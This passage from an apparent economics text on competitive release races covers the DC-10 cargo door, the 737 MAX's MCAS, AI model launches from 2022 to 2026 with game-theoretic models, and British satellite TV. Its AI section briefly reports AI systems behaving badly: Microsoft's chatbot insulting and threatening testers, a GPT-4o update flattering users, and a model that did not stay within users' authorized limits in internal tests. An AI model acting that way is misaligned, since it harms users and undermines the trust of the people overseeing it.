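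Some of Lockheed's losses had other causes. Rolls-Royce, which made the TriStar's engines, went bankrupt in February 1971, largely because of the cost of developing them. The bankruptcy delayed the aircraft and nearly ruined Lockheed, which survived with the help of $250 million in loans guaranteed by the US government. The rise in oil prices from 1973 then reduced demand. Airlines gained from the rivalry because they could use each manufacturer's offers to bargain with the other. Airbus, a new European company, also gained. Its A300 entered service in 1974 and did much the same job with two engines, the number Kolk had originally wanted.

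### The DC-10's cargo door

Most airliner cabin doors work like bath plugs, held shut by the pressure inside. The DC-10's cargo doors opened outward, which saved space in the hold, and relied on latches to stay closed. An electric motor drove the latches into place. A worker then pushed down an outside handle, which slid locking pins behind them. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins should have jammed and stopped the handle. But the linkage could bend, so a worker could force the handle down and leave the door looking locked when it was not.

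A cargo door that blew off in flight endangered the whole aircraft. Air rushed out of the hold while the cabin above stayed pressurized, and the pressure difference could break the cabin floor, which held the cables that controlled the tail. McDonnell Douglas saw this happen during a pressure test on the ground in May 1970, more than a year before the DC-10 carried passengers. It added a small vent that was supposed to stay open unless the door had locked, but the fault remained.

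On June 12, 1972, a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario. Part of the floor collapsed and damaged the controls. The captain, Bryce McCormick, had practiced steering with the engines in a simulator, and he landed in Detroit with all 67 people on board alive. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order repairs, recommended changing the door's lock and adding vents to the floor. The FAA could have required these changes, but its head, John Shaffer, agreed with McDonnell Douglas that the company would ask airlines to make them.

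Convair was the subcontractor that built the doors. Two weeks after the Windsor accident, one of its engineers, Dan Applegate, predicted in a memo to his managers that more doors would open over the next twenty years and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. The managers did not pass the warning on, partly because they feared that Convair would have to pay for the repairs.

On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door shortly after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. Factory records wrongly showed that workers had fitted a part to strengthen the lock. The French investigators concluded that the Windsor accident had already made the risks evident and that no effective correction had followed. The FAA made the repairs compulsory only after this crash.

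McDonnell Douglas was racing Lockheed, and the DC-10 entered passenger service three and a half years after its first order, about two years less than the Comet's development took. But Lockheed developed the TriStar almost as quickly, and no TriStar crashed because of its cargo door. The race may have made it more tempting to patch the DC-10's door than to redesign it before the launch. For the 21 months between Windsor and the Paris crash, the clearest evidence concerns who would pay for the repairs and the harm that a public order would do to the company's reputation. The race to launch cannot explain that delay, because the DC-10 was already in service, though competition for later sales may have played a part.

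### Boeing answers the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised fuel savings of up to 15%. Boeing did not at first plan to copy it. In January 2011 James Albaugh, head of its airliner division, told employees he expected Boeing to design a new small aircraft instead, perhaps for the end of the decade.

That spring the head of American Airlines told Boeing that the airline was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, including 130 A320neos, and agreed to buy 100 existing 737s and 100 of a version with new engines that Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing launched it in August, with commitments for 496 aircraft from five airlines, and called it the 737 MAX.

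This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the US House Transportation Committee, which oversees aviation. They collected about 600,000 pages of records and interviewed Boeing managers during an 18-month investigation.

In the hospital example, the second buyer has no reason to hurry because the race to be first is over. Boeing was also second, but it hurried because each large order was a new race, and an airline that chose Airbus might not buy from Boeing again for many years.

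When Boeing put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, the time it saved may have mattered as much as the money. In 2011 an industry analyst put the cost of a new design at about $10 billion and the cost of new engines for the 737 at about $3 billion. The credit-rating agency Moody's later estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, and by 2018 Boeing was building 52 aircraft of the 737 family a month. If all of them had earned that much, losing a year's sales would have cost roughly $7.5 billion to $9.4 billion, more than the $7 billion saved on development. This overstates the cost of waiting, since Boeing could have kept selling the older 737.

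Boeing also wanted to keep the advantage of its installed base. Thousands of pilots already flew the 737, and airlines would save money if those pilots could switch to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing made avoiding this training a goal of the program, and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed it.

The 737 MAX entered passenger service in May 2017, sixteen months after the A320neo. By then the MAX had more than 3,600 orders and was the fastest-selling aircraft in Boeing's history.

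### MCAS and the two crashes

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which can cause a stall, where the wings lose lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

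The original version of MCAS worked only at high speed and needed signals from two different kinds of sensor. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and allowed it to move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The new version needed only a signal from a sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Each MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used one at a time, so a single false reading could set it off. It could also act again after the pilots had corrected it. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) describes this as a violation of an FAA requirement.

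On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer motor. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times, and it crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, another false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

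Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize a fault in MCAS as a familiar problem with the stabilizer and follow an existing procedure. It argued that the aircraft had met the FAA's rules and that the crashes resulted from a chain of events. In April 2019 its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, accepted that Boeing was responsible for removing the risk MCAS had added.

The Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash supports parts of both accounts. Its nine contributing factors include MCAS's reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, and the lack of information about MCAS in the manuals. It also lists a repair shop's miscalibration of a sensor and the crew's poor handling of the emergency. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their 2022 final report. The US safety board agreed that MCAS played a central part but objected that the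 Ethiopians had paid too little attention to how the crew flew the aircraft.

By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, almost twice the estimated cost of the new aircraft it had decided not to build. Airlines that had bought the MAX lost money too. Southwest reportedly lost $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded aircraft, or about $2.3 million a day in total. Airbus gained most from Boeing's trouble. In October 2025 the A320 family overtook the 737 as the most-delivered airliner in history.

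### How much the schedule explains

The House Transportation Committee found much evidence of schedule pressure. Managers kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to milestones such as the first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, called it an "excitement generator", but also said it reminded staff of the schedule. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one kind of cockpit electronics testing to save money. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory, warned that pressure to build aircraft faster was affecting quality and safety.

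This pressure is harder to connect to the crashes. Pierson warned about the factory, while MCAS behaved as Boeing had designed it to. The false readings on the Lion Air aircraft came from a replacement sensor a mechanic had fitted the day before the crash. The committee did not show that the cut in test hours caused anyone to miss the fault in MCAS. The schedule was also not especially short. Boeing took about five years and nine months from launch to first passenger flight, some seven months longer than Airbus took with the A320neo.

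The goal of avoiding simulator training is easier to connect to MCAS. At a June 2013 meeting, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring more scrutiny and training. Hours after Boeing approved the stronger version of MCAS in March 2016, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed without knowing that MCAS had been strengthened. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Because the manual omitted MCAS, most pilots did not know it existed.

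Managers also rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup airspeed indicator in 2013, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have required simulator training. These decisions look more like cutting costs than rushing to meet a deadline. But Boeing offered airlines lower training costs because it was competing with Airbus, so competition may have made the MAX less safe even if the schedule did not.

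An expert committee appointed by the US Secretary of Transportation was less critical. It reported in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was effective, and that treating the MAX as a completely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. The 737's old design may also have contributed to the disaster. Airbus faced the same competition without a comparable disaster, but its A320 stands higher off the ground, so Airbus could fit larger engines without moving them as far.

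### Regulators who depend on the manufacturer

Regulators cannot check every part of an aircraft, and the manufacturer knows its own design best. The British government left much of the Comet's certification to the Air Registration Board, whose 18 members included four from aircraft manufacturers and four from airlines. The board let de Havilland's own inspectors check the company's work. Some people at the Comet inquiry suggested that inspectors should answer to the board instead. The court disagreed because a second set of inspectors would add cost and manufacturers should feel responsible for their own aircraft.

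In the United States, too, company employees carried out about three-quarters of the inspections for the DC-10's certification. During the MAX's development, the FAA let some Boeing employees judge on its behalf whether designs met its rules. The House Transportation Committee found several cases in which these employees did not pass on important information. In 2012, for example, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Government guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds. Four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The rules did not require Boeing to report it.

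Pressure from employers may explain some of this silence. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2020 a draft survey of FAA safety staff found that 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

Regulators' dependence on manufacturers for information matters most after a first accident. In December 2018, between the two MAX crashes, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. British officials had let the Comet return to service on the basis of modifications that its maker and airline had helped to choose, and the FAA had left fixing the DC-10's door to McDonnell Douglas. Manufacturers have a strong reason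 to keep an aircraft flying when customers might switch to a rival. But the Comet had no rival in service in 1954, so competition cannot be the whole explanation. Regulators also have little basis for overruling a manufacturer when they must rely on it to tell them what went wrong.

In December 2020, a month after the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in the United States, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on the agency's behalf. Boeing also changed MCAS to compare both sensors, stopped it from activating repeatedly, and dropped its opposition to simulator training.

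In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid criminal prosecution. Most of this went to airlines, and $244 million was a fine. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to prevent further violations. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the charge in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the case that November, though he criticized the agreement, and some of the victims' families appealed.

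In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX and had FAA inspectors do it instead. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the company and the FAA's inspectors taking alternate weeks.

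## The race to release AI models, 2022 to 2026

AI companies have mostly chosen their own release dates, whereas an airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator certifies it. A rival's plans can therefore affect an AI company's release dates directly. Company documents and news reports give a fairly detailed record of how the companies chose those dates from 2022 to 2026. Some of the haste is well documented, but other claims of haste rest on anonymous sources or on release dates that fall close together.

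### ChatGPT and the replies to it

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's staff were preparing to release its GPT-4 model when an executive told them to launch a chatbot built on an older model within two weeks, Roose (2023) reported in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid being upstaged by other companies, according to the programmer Simon Willison's summary of the article, a blog post with the same title. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 as what Semafor's *ChatGPT turns 3* (2025) called a "low-key research preview".

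Other companies were holding back chatbots of their own. Google had shown its chatbot, LaMDA, in public but had not released it. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

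ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, and Google's managers declared a "code red", according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*. On February 6, 2023, Google announced a chatbot called Bard. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine. Bard's first advertisement included a false claim about a space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Microsoft's chatbot insulted and threatened some testers, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

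ChatGPT probably pushed other companies to release their products, according to the AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*. In it, the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, calls the competition a race to the bottom. The two-week order and the timing of other companies' responses support her view. The more serious accusations depend on what employees told reporters. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that Google staff had called Bard a "pathological liar" in internal messages and that a manager had overruled a review that found it unready. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority.

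OpenAI took longer to release GPT-4 itself, which it finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the company asked forecasters which choices would speed up the race between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch less would slow it down, but OpenAI still launched in March.

### Shorter safety tests

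OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were over. A member of the testing team confirmed the short schedule to the newspaper and said it was not the best way to do the work. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

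The Wall Street Journal also reported in September that testers had worked 20-hour days without time to check their results, and that a later analysis found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's rules allowed. OpenAI disputed that finding. It had rated the model's persuasiveness "medium", the highest rating at which its rules permitted a release. There is good evidence that the schedule was short, but not that GPT-4o broke the rules.

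The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, and that some had less than a week with its o3 model. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. METR wrote that it had tested o3 before release in a relatively short time, and that the model could probably do better than its results showed. METR's remark is first-hand evidence that time limited what testers learned about o3, though shorter testing isn't always worse.

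Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which states the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic had added a similar exception to its policy in October 2024.

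These exceptions alone cannot start a race to lower safeguards. If every company had OpenAI's clause and followed it, none would be the first to lower its safeguards. But a single company without such a policy could lead all the others to lower theirs, even if they would have preferred not to.

OpenAI declared its own "code red" in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook its models on many tests. It released GPT-5.2 about ten days later. An OpenAI executive said the model had been in preparation for many months and the code red did not determine the release date. Outsiders have no good way to check this, or to tell whether one company's launch prompted another's in most cases where the two fall close together.

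### Restricted releases in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, in a program called Project Glasswing, to let them repair their systems first. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* calls this restricted release an unusual step. Anthropic had begun using the first version internally on February 24, and the public still did not have access four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures.

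Governments also began to influence release dates. The essay describes US export controls that delayed another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, and restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement about a government directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Several models launched within days of each other in September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, according to 9to5Mac, and OpenAI began giving selected customers GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to the news agency AFP. The close dates are weak evidence that the companies rushed, because a launch takes weeks to prepare. In August, OpenAI had also restricted its own staff's work on Astra until it could strengthen its security.

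In two other decisions that month, companies held back models rather than rush them out. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported, in a story carried by Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what its users had authorized in internal tests. Rivals kept launching models in the meantime. Two days later Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, though it too restricted access at first.

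The delays show that a company at the frontier will sometimes accept the disadvantage of a late release when it has found a specific fault. Competition may still matter, since nobody knows how long each company would have waited without rivals.

### Two companies and a technology that may be unsafe

Choi and colleagues built a model to find out when competition makes companies release AI too early. In the model, two companies have similar systems, and each can release its system now or test it privately and decide in the next period.

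Each system is unsafe with probability λ. An unsafe system causes an accident as soon as a company releases it. The company then pays damages *L* and withdraws the system, which prevents further harm. Private testing detects an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one. A number ρ between 0 and 1 measures how closely the two companies' risks are linked. If ρ is 1, either both systems are safe or neither is.

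Companies that release together split the profits and damages equally. If one releases first and its system proves safe, it keeps a share *k* of the market after the other arrives. This share is more than half because the leader has had time to collect data from its users and because those users may find it inconvenient to switch.

Suppose a safe system earns 100 per period for a company that has the market to itself, and an accident costs 100. The systems have a 55% chance of being unsafe, their risks are perfectly linked, and testing catches every fault. A company that releases first keeps 65% of the market. The expected profits over the two periods are as follows:

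- If both release now, each has a 45% chance of earning 50 twice and a 55% chance of losing 50, which comes to 17.5.
- If both wait, they release only if the systems are safe, and each earns 45% of 50, or 22.5.
- If only one releases now, it has a 45% chance of earning 100 and then 65, and a 55% chance of losing 100, which comes to 19.25. The other earns 45% of 35, or 15.75.

The table gives these profits, rounded, and those for three variations. The risks are perfectly linked in all four.

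| Situation | Both release now | Both wait | Releasing alone | Waiting while the rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% risk, perfect tests, leader keeps 65% | 17.5 | 22.5 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| 55% risk, perfect tests, leader keeps 80% | 17.5 | 22.5 | 26.0 | 9.0 |
| 60% risk, tests catch 75% of faults, leader keeps 65% | 10.0 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 75% risk, tests catch 90% of faults, leader keeps 65% | −12.5 | 5.4 | −33.8 | 8.8 |

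### The fear of missing out

In the top row, a company that expects its rival to wait should also wait, because 22.5 is more than 19.3. A company that expects its rival to release now should release now too, because 17.5 is more than 15.8. So there are two equilibria, one where both companies wait and a worse one where both release now. Choi and colleagues call the worse one a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out, since each company rushes only because it expects the other to.

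A rival's release makes rushing more attractive because the two companies share the losses from a possible accident. A company that releases now instead of after the tests loses 10 on average if it releases alone, but only 5 if its rival releases too. Keeping the rival from getting ahead gains the company 6.75 on average, which is the 45% chance that both systems are safe times the 15 points of market share above an equal split. This gain is larger than the loss of 5 but smaller than the loss of 10.

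If the leader keeps 80% of the market, the gain rises to 13.5, and each company releases now whatever it expects the other to do. Each ends up with 17.5, when each could have had 22.5 if both had waited, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Similar technology makes the race more likely. If the two risks were independent, both systems would be safe only about 20% of the time, and the gain in the top row would fall to 3, so both companies would wait. A larger market share is valuable only if the rival also has a safe product to sell, which is more likely when the two systems resemble each other.

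### How rising risk changes the outcome

With a 60% risk and weaker tests, the companies make the opposite mistake. A company that lets its rival go first learns from the rival's release whether its own system is safe, and earns 14 instead of 10. A company that goes first alone earns 6, less than the 6.9 it gets if both wait. So both wait, as in the penguin effect, although each would earn 10 if they released together.

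With a 75% risk, releasing now loses money whatever the other company does, so both wait. They would make the same choice if they could coordinate.

Choi and colleagues found the same order in general, for an accident that costs as much as one period's profit. When the risk is just above 50%, competition can cause a race to the bottom. At higher risks it can cause too little early release, and above about 73% it causes neither. If the leader keeps 65% of the market, the possible mistake switches from racing to hesitating at a risk of about 57%. Whether either mistake occurs also depends on how good the tests are and how closely the risks are linked.

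These risks are high only because an accident costs the company little. If an accident cost the company 99 times a period's profit, any risk above 1% would make an untested release unprofitable over a single period.

Choi and colleagues assume in this comparison that when there are two equilibria, the companies reach the one they both prefer. Races become much more common without this assumption. That matters for AI because companies that distrust each other may well expect the worse equilibrium.

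In the model, a company should also be legally liable for the same fraction of the harm as it receives of the benefits. If customers gain 3 for every 1 that the company earns in profit, the company should pay for a quarter of the damage. This gives the two companies the right incentives as a pair, but each can still be tempted to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest either reducing the leader's advantage, for instance by supporting AI models that anyone can download, or regulating releases directly.

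The assumption that a company can undo a release is reasonable for a chatbot that runs on the company's servers, but it fails for a downloadable model because nobody can recall the copies. The theoretical model also leaves out spending on safety, which affects the risk in practice.

Google and Anthropic both held back their chatbots in 2022, when the technology was unproven, and released them once OpenAI had shown that the public would accept a flawed one. That fits the third row of the table. However, Anthropic's stated reason for waiting was safety research, and neither company said it was waiting to see how another company's release went.

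### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. Tan starts from the theory of real options, which explains why a firm usually gains by waiting when it is unsure about an investment it cannot undo. Tan argues that a race for AGI can remove this reason to wait, even when the expected result of deploying is a loss.

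Two rivals, such as the United States and China, can each deploy an AGI worth *V* at a cost of *I*. It is safe with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*, whoever deployed it. The rival that did not deploy receives a share *S* of the value if all goes well. The payoffs are

*L* = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* for the leader, and

*F* = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D* for the follower.

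Both payoffs include the expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Leading is therefore better than following whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose that *I* is 10, *D* is 200, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets no share of *V*. Each rival prefers leading to following once *V* passes 12.5, but the leader expects to gain from deploying only if *V* is above 62.5. Tan calls the range in between the suicide region. If *V* is 40, the leader expects to lose 18 and the follower expects to lose 40, so each would rather be the leader. Doubling *D*, the harm from a catastrophe, raises the upper limit to 112.5 but leaves the lower limit at 12.5, so the region grows.

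Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so the damage a war would cause deters it from attacking but not from waiting. In Tan's race, a country that holds back still suffers if its rival's AGI goes wrong.

A rival that considers itself more careful has an even stronger reason to rush. If it puts its own chance of a safe result at 80% and the other's at 70%, deploying first appears to reduce its expected harm by 20. That is more than the cost of 10, so it would deploy even if the AGI were worth nothing. Both rivals can have this reason at once, since each can believe it is the more careful one.

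The argument depends on each rival believing that the other will deploy. If neither deploys, both get 0, which is better than losing 18, so a rival that trusted the other to wait would also wait. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and takes the other side's progress as given. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the rivals choose beforehand whether to race, and restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe is larger than the advantage of going first. Trust is still fragile in Tan's setting, because *V* keeps growing and each rival can foresee a time when the other would gain by deploying.

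Tan proposes making whoever deploys an uncertified AGI forfeit a deposit. In his model, the deposit would have to be twice the loss from the catastrophe for the rivals to deploy at the time that is best for them jointly, and he accepts that a deposit that large is impossible for a global disaster. A smaller deposit would still narrow the region. Another remedy is to promise the follower part of the prize. With the numbers above, the region disappears if the follower's share is about 44%.

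### How much the leader keeps

Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, so *S* is close to zero. The market for AI models has not worked that way so far. By the third anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the lead had changed hands so often that Quartz compared the race to musical chairs. In the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 points on September 7, 2026, and by the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

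A short technical lead could still be valuable if it brought customers who stayed. The evidence is mixed:

- Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine before Google did, but Bing's share of searches worldwide rose by less than one percentage point in 2023, according to the traffic-measurement firm StatCounter.
- ChatGPT's share of visits to AI chatbot websites fell from about 87% to about 65% in the year to January 2026, according to Similarweb, another firm that measures web traffic. Gemini's share rose from about 6% to more than 20%.
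- Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that OpenAI's share of business use had halved since 2023, from 50% to 25%. Yet only 11% of the businesses it surveyed had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier.

Individual customers seem to stay with their provider, but the market is growing fast enough for latecomers to overtake the leader. Choi and colleagues expect the leader's advantage to come partly from user data, but they cite Hagiu and Wright, who find that this effect is weaker when rivals can get similar data or when more data soon stops helping. Personal assistants that learn their users' habits could make switching harder.

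ChatGPT had 65% of visits after three years, about the same as the leader's share in the top row of the earlier table, where both racing and waiting are equilibria. Visits are a crude measure of profit, and ChatGPT faces several rivals instead of one. Still, the comparison suggests that AI companies may race more because they expect their rivals to race than because coming second is ruinous.

A larger share for the follower also shrinks Tan's suicide region but does not remove it. If the follower got a third of the prize, each rival would want to deploy first once *V* passed 37.5 instead of 12.5, but the leader would still expect a loss until *V* reached about 94.

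Tan would answer that today's chatbots are a poor guide to AGI, because a system that improves itself could turn a lead of a few months into permanent dominance. Current products cannot show whether this would happen. A company may also have a longer lead with its unreleased models than with its public ones. The assumption of a winner-take-all prize is therefore weak for ordinary product launches and untested for the race to AGI.

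### The case for releasing early

Public use can reveal faults that private testing misses, as in Choi and colleagues' model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made it flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. The company's standard tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Users noticed at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

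Learning this way can also expose people to harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o. They alleged that the company had rushed the model's release to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues for early release on different grounds. A company that withholds its best model can still use it to build the next one, which widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about. A small group gains power, while outside researchers, officials and the public have less time to understand the technology and respond. The essay concludes that a company should delay public release only if it also slows its development and internal use. On this view, Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

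The essay acknowledges that a public release gives criminals new tools. A release also gives competitors a model to imitate or use in their own research, which speeds up the race as a whole. The essay calls this speed-up plausibly the biggest drawback, and its conclusion is tentative. It also argues that giving a model to selected partners misses most of the benefits of a full release.

The case for early release is therefore stronger when the greatest danger is a secret concentration of power, and weaker when the model would immediately help attackers. The essay rated the risk of a catastrophe from models like Mythos as quite low, but Anthropic held Mythos back, so it evidently did not find this sufficient reason for release.

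Delay can also lead to more deaths if AI would save lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would increase people's expected remaining years as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 42.

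That calculation compares launching at once with never launching. When Bostrom allows safety to improve over time, he finds that waiting is often better, though usually for less than ten years. He favors reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His analysis covers only people alive now. Including future generations would make extinction far worse, and the enormous gain in life expectancy is an assumption.

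### Giving defenders a head start

Companies can also release a model in stages. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models a bank and an attacker who both use AI to search for weaknesses in the bank's software. The bank repairs the weaknesses it finds, but the attacker needs to find only one. If the bank gets the AI first, it can make repairs before the attacker can start searching.

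The bank uses this time well only if a breach would be expensive for it, so Gans asks how much of the harm it should pay for. Full liability can be a mistake, because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its software quickly will hurry to attack first, and the bank's extra spending on defense can then exceed the harm it prevents. A longer window makes heavier liability more useful, because the bank can respond to the liability while the attacker has no access. If the window is long enough, full liability is best.

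But a long window also keeps everyone else from using the AI. The best policy may be to withhold the model, release it in stages, or release it to everyone at once, depending on how valuable wider access is. When AI makes searching faster for both sides, staged access is best in more situations, though the window need not be longer.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains why giving attackers and defenders the same tool does not make them equal. A defender has to find a weakness, write a repair, test it, release it and wait for people to install it. An attacker only has to find the weakness and write a working attack, and can also study a published repair to learn what was wrong. In the paper's model, giving both sides a better AI at the same time can leave the defender worse off, while giving it to the defender first helps. The best length for this early access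 balances the benefit to the defender against what the developer loses by delaying its public launch.

Landolt and colleagues note that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 weaknesses before any public release. This is good evidence that defenders can use a head start. Their estimate of how much a head start helps is less certain, because they took attackers' and defenders' abilities from a panel of language models, not from measurements of real attacks.

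Regulators could require something similar. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release a system immediately or must test it in a restricted setting, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on risky systems because a regulator cannot know how dangerous a developer thinks its system is.

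A fixed waiting period may work less well. In a model from *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), a paper not yet peer reviewed, companies respond to a mandatory delay by racing to announce their AI systems. Announcing a system fixes its quality before the wait begins, so the public ends up with a worse product. A minimum quality standard avoids this problem in the same model.

Gans, like Landolt and colleagues, studies a single AI that one developer controls. With several developers, defenders lose their head start as soon as any developer releases an equally capable model to everyone. In September 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, so the launch did not end the head start that Anthropic had given its partners. If any developer made a comparable model downloadable, both companies' partners would lose their head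 start.

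## Two satellite broadcasters losing money, 1989 to 1990

In 1990 two companies fought a war of attrition over British satellite television, a market that was still too small for both of them.

British Satellite Broadcasting (BSB) won an exclusive franchise from the regulator in December 1986 and expected to have the business to itself. It bought its own satellites and had to use a new picture format called MAC. In June 1988 Rupert Murdoch, who owned several British newspapers, announced a rival service called Sky. He did not need the franchise because he rented channels on Astra, a Luxembourg satellite, and he used the format that British televisions already received.

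Sky began broadcasting on February 5, 1989. Andrew Neil, its chairman at the time, recalled in The Independent's *Dish of the day* (1999) that the headquarters were "three sheds in a muddy field". BSB planned to start that September, but problems with its receiving equipment delayed the launch. It reached cable customers on March 25, 1990, and homes with dishes on April 29, according to Terra Media's *British Satellite Broadcasting*.

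Many viewers waited to see which company would survive, because a dish and receiver for one service did not work with the other. According to The Media Leader's *BSkyB* (1991), 1.2 million homes received satellite television directly when the contest ended, and only 175,000 of them had BSB's square dishes. The same source gives the two companies' combined losses as £11 million a week. The technology website Tekkiepix estimates that Sky was losing £2 million a week in late 1990 and BSB four times as much. On November 2, 1990, the companies announced that they would merge.

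### How long a fight should last

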